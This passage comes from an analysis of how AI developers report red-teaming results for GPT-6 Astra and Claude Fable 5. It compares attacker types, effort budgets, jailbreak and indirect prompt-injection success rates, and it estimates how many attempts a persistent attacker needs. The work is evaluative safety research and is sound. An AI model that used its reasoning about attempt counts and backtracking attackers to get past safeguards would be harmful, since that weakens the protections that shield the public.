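To apply any of this to a real release, a reader needs to know who attacked the model and how hard they tried. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting what capabilities and tools the attacker had, whether the attacker could deceive people, and what counted as success. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a fair amount of this in 2026.

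| Test | Attacker | Effort | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Models such as GPT-Red | Prompts written to beat earlier models | Model's own training only | High refusal rates |
| GPT-6 Astra, conversations | Adaptive attackers from internal red teaming | Reported by number of attempts | Model's own training only | Better than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber tasks | Automated red team | 400 turns, with the option to go back when blocked | Fable's safeguards on | 5.4% succeeded |
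| Claude Fable 5, bounty | Outside participants | Over 1,000 hours | Fable's safeguards on | No universal jailbreak |

OpenAI's second test comes closest to what a safeguards argument needs because it measures how robustness changes with effort. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. A single success rate can hide how much persistence helps an attacker. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. Automated sessions on Crucible averaged more attempts than that. Failures probably cluster in a few scenarios, so the number of attempts needed could be much lower for some targets and higher for others.

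The fixed test is weaker evidence because the attackers had written its prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra may do well partly because nobody had adapted the prompts to it. But OpenAI ran both tests without the extra filters that protect the public product, which makes Astra look easier to misuse than it is for an ordinary user.

Reporting only whether someone found a universal jailbreak also loses information. SC Media reports that more than 1,000 hours of red teaming on Fable 5 produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues' calculation would use these partial successes, because even a few answered requests can help a novice make progress. In its executive summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak but doesn't give the hours spent searching. It ran most of its evaluations itself and gave outside testers versions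 of the model with and without harmlessness training.

Testing models both with and without safeguards improves on earlier practice. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025) criticized most companies for reporting only one or the other. Its tests show why both matter. GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry knowledge, scoring 70–75% on a set of questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A safeguards argument needs both measurements, one for the unprotected curve and one for the delay.

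Comparing one developer's results with another's is harder. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate can count as a measurement of safety. The 5.4% for Fable 5 and the 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra came from attackers with different goals, targets and budgets, so the figures don't show that Astra is safer. Clymer and colleagues' calculation requires an estimate of how many days a novice would need to get past the safeguards, which neither figure provides.
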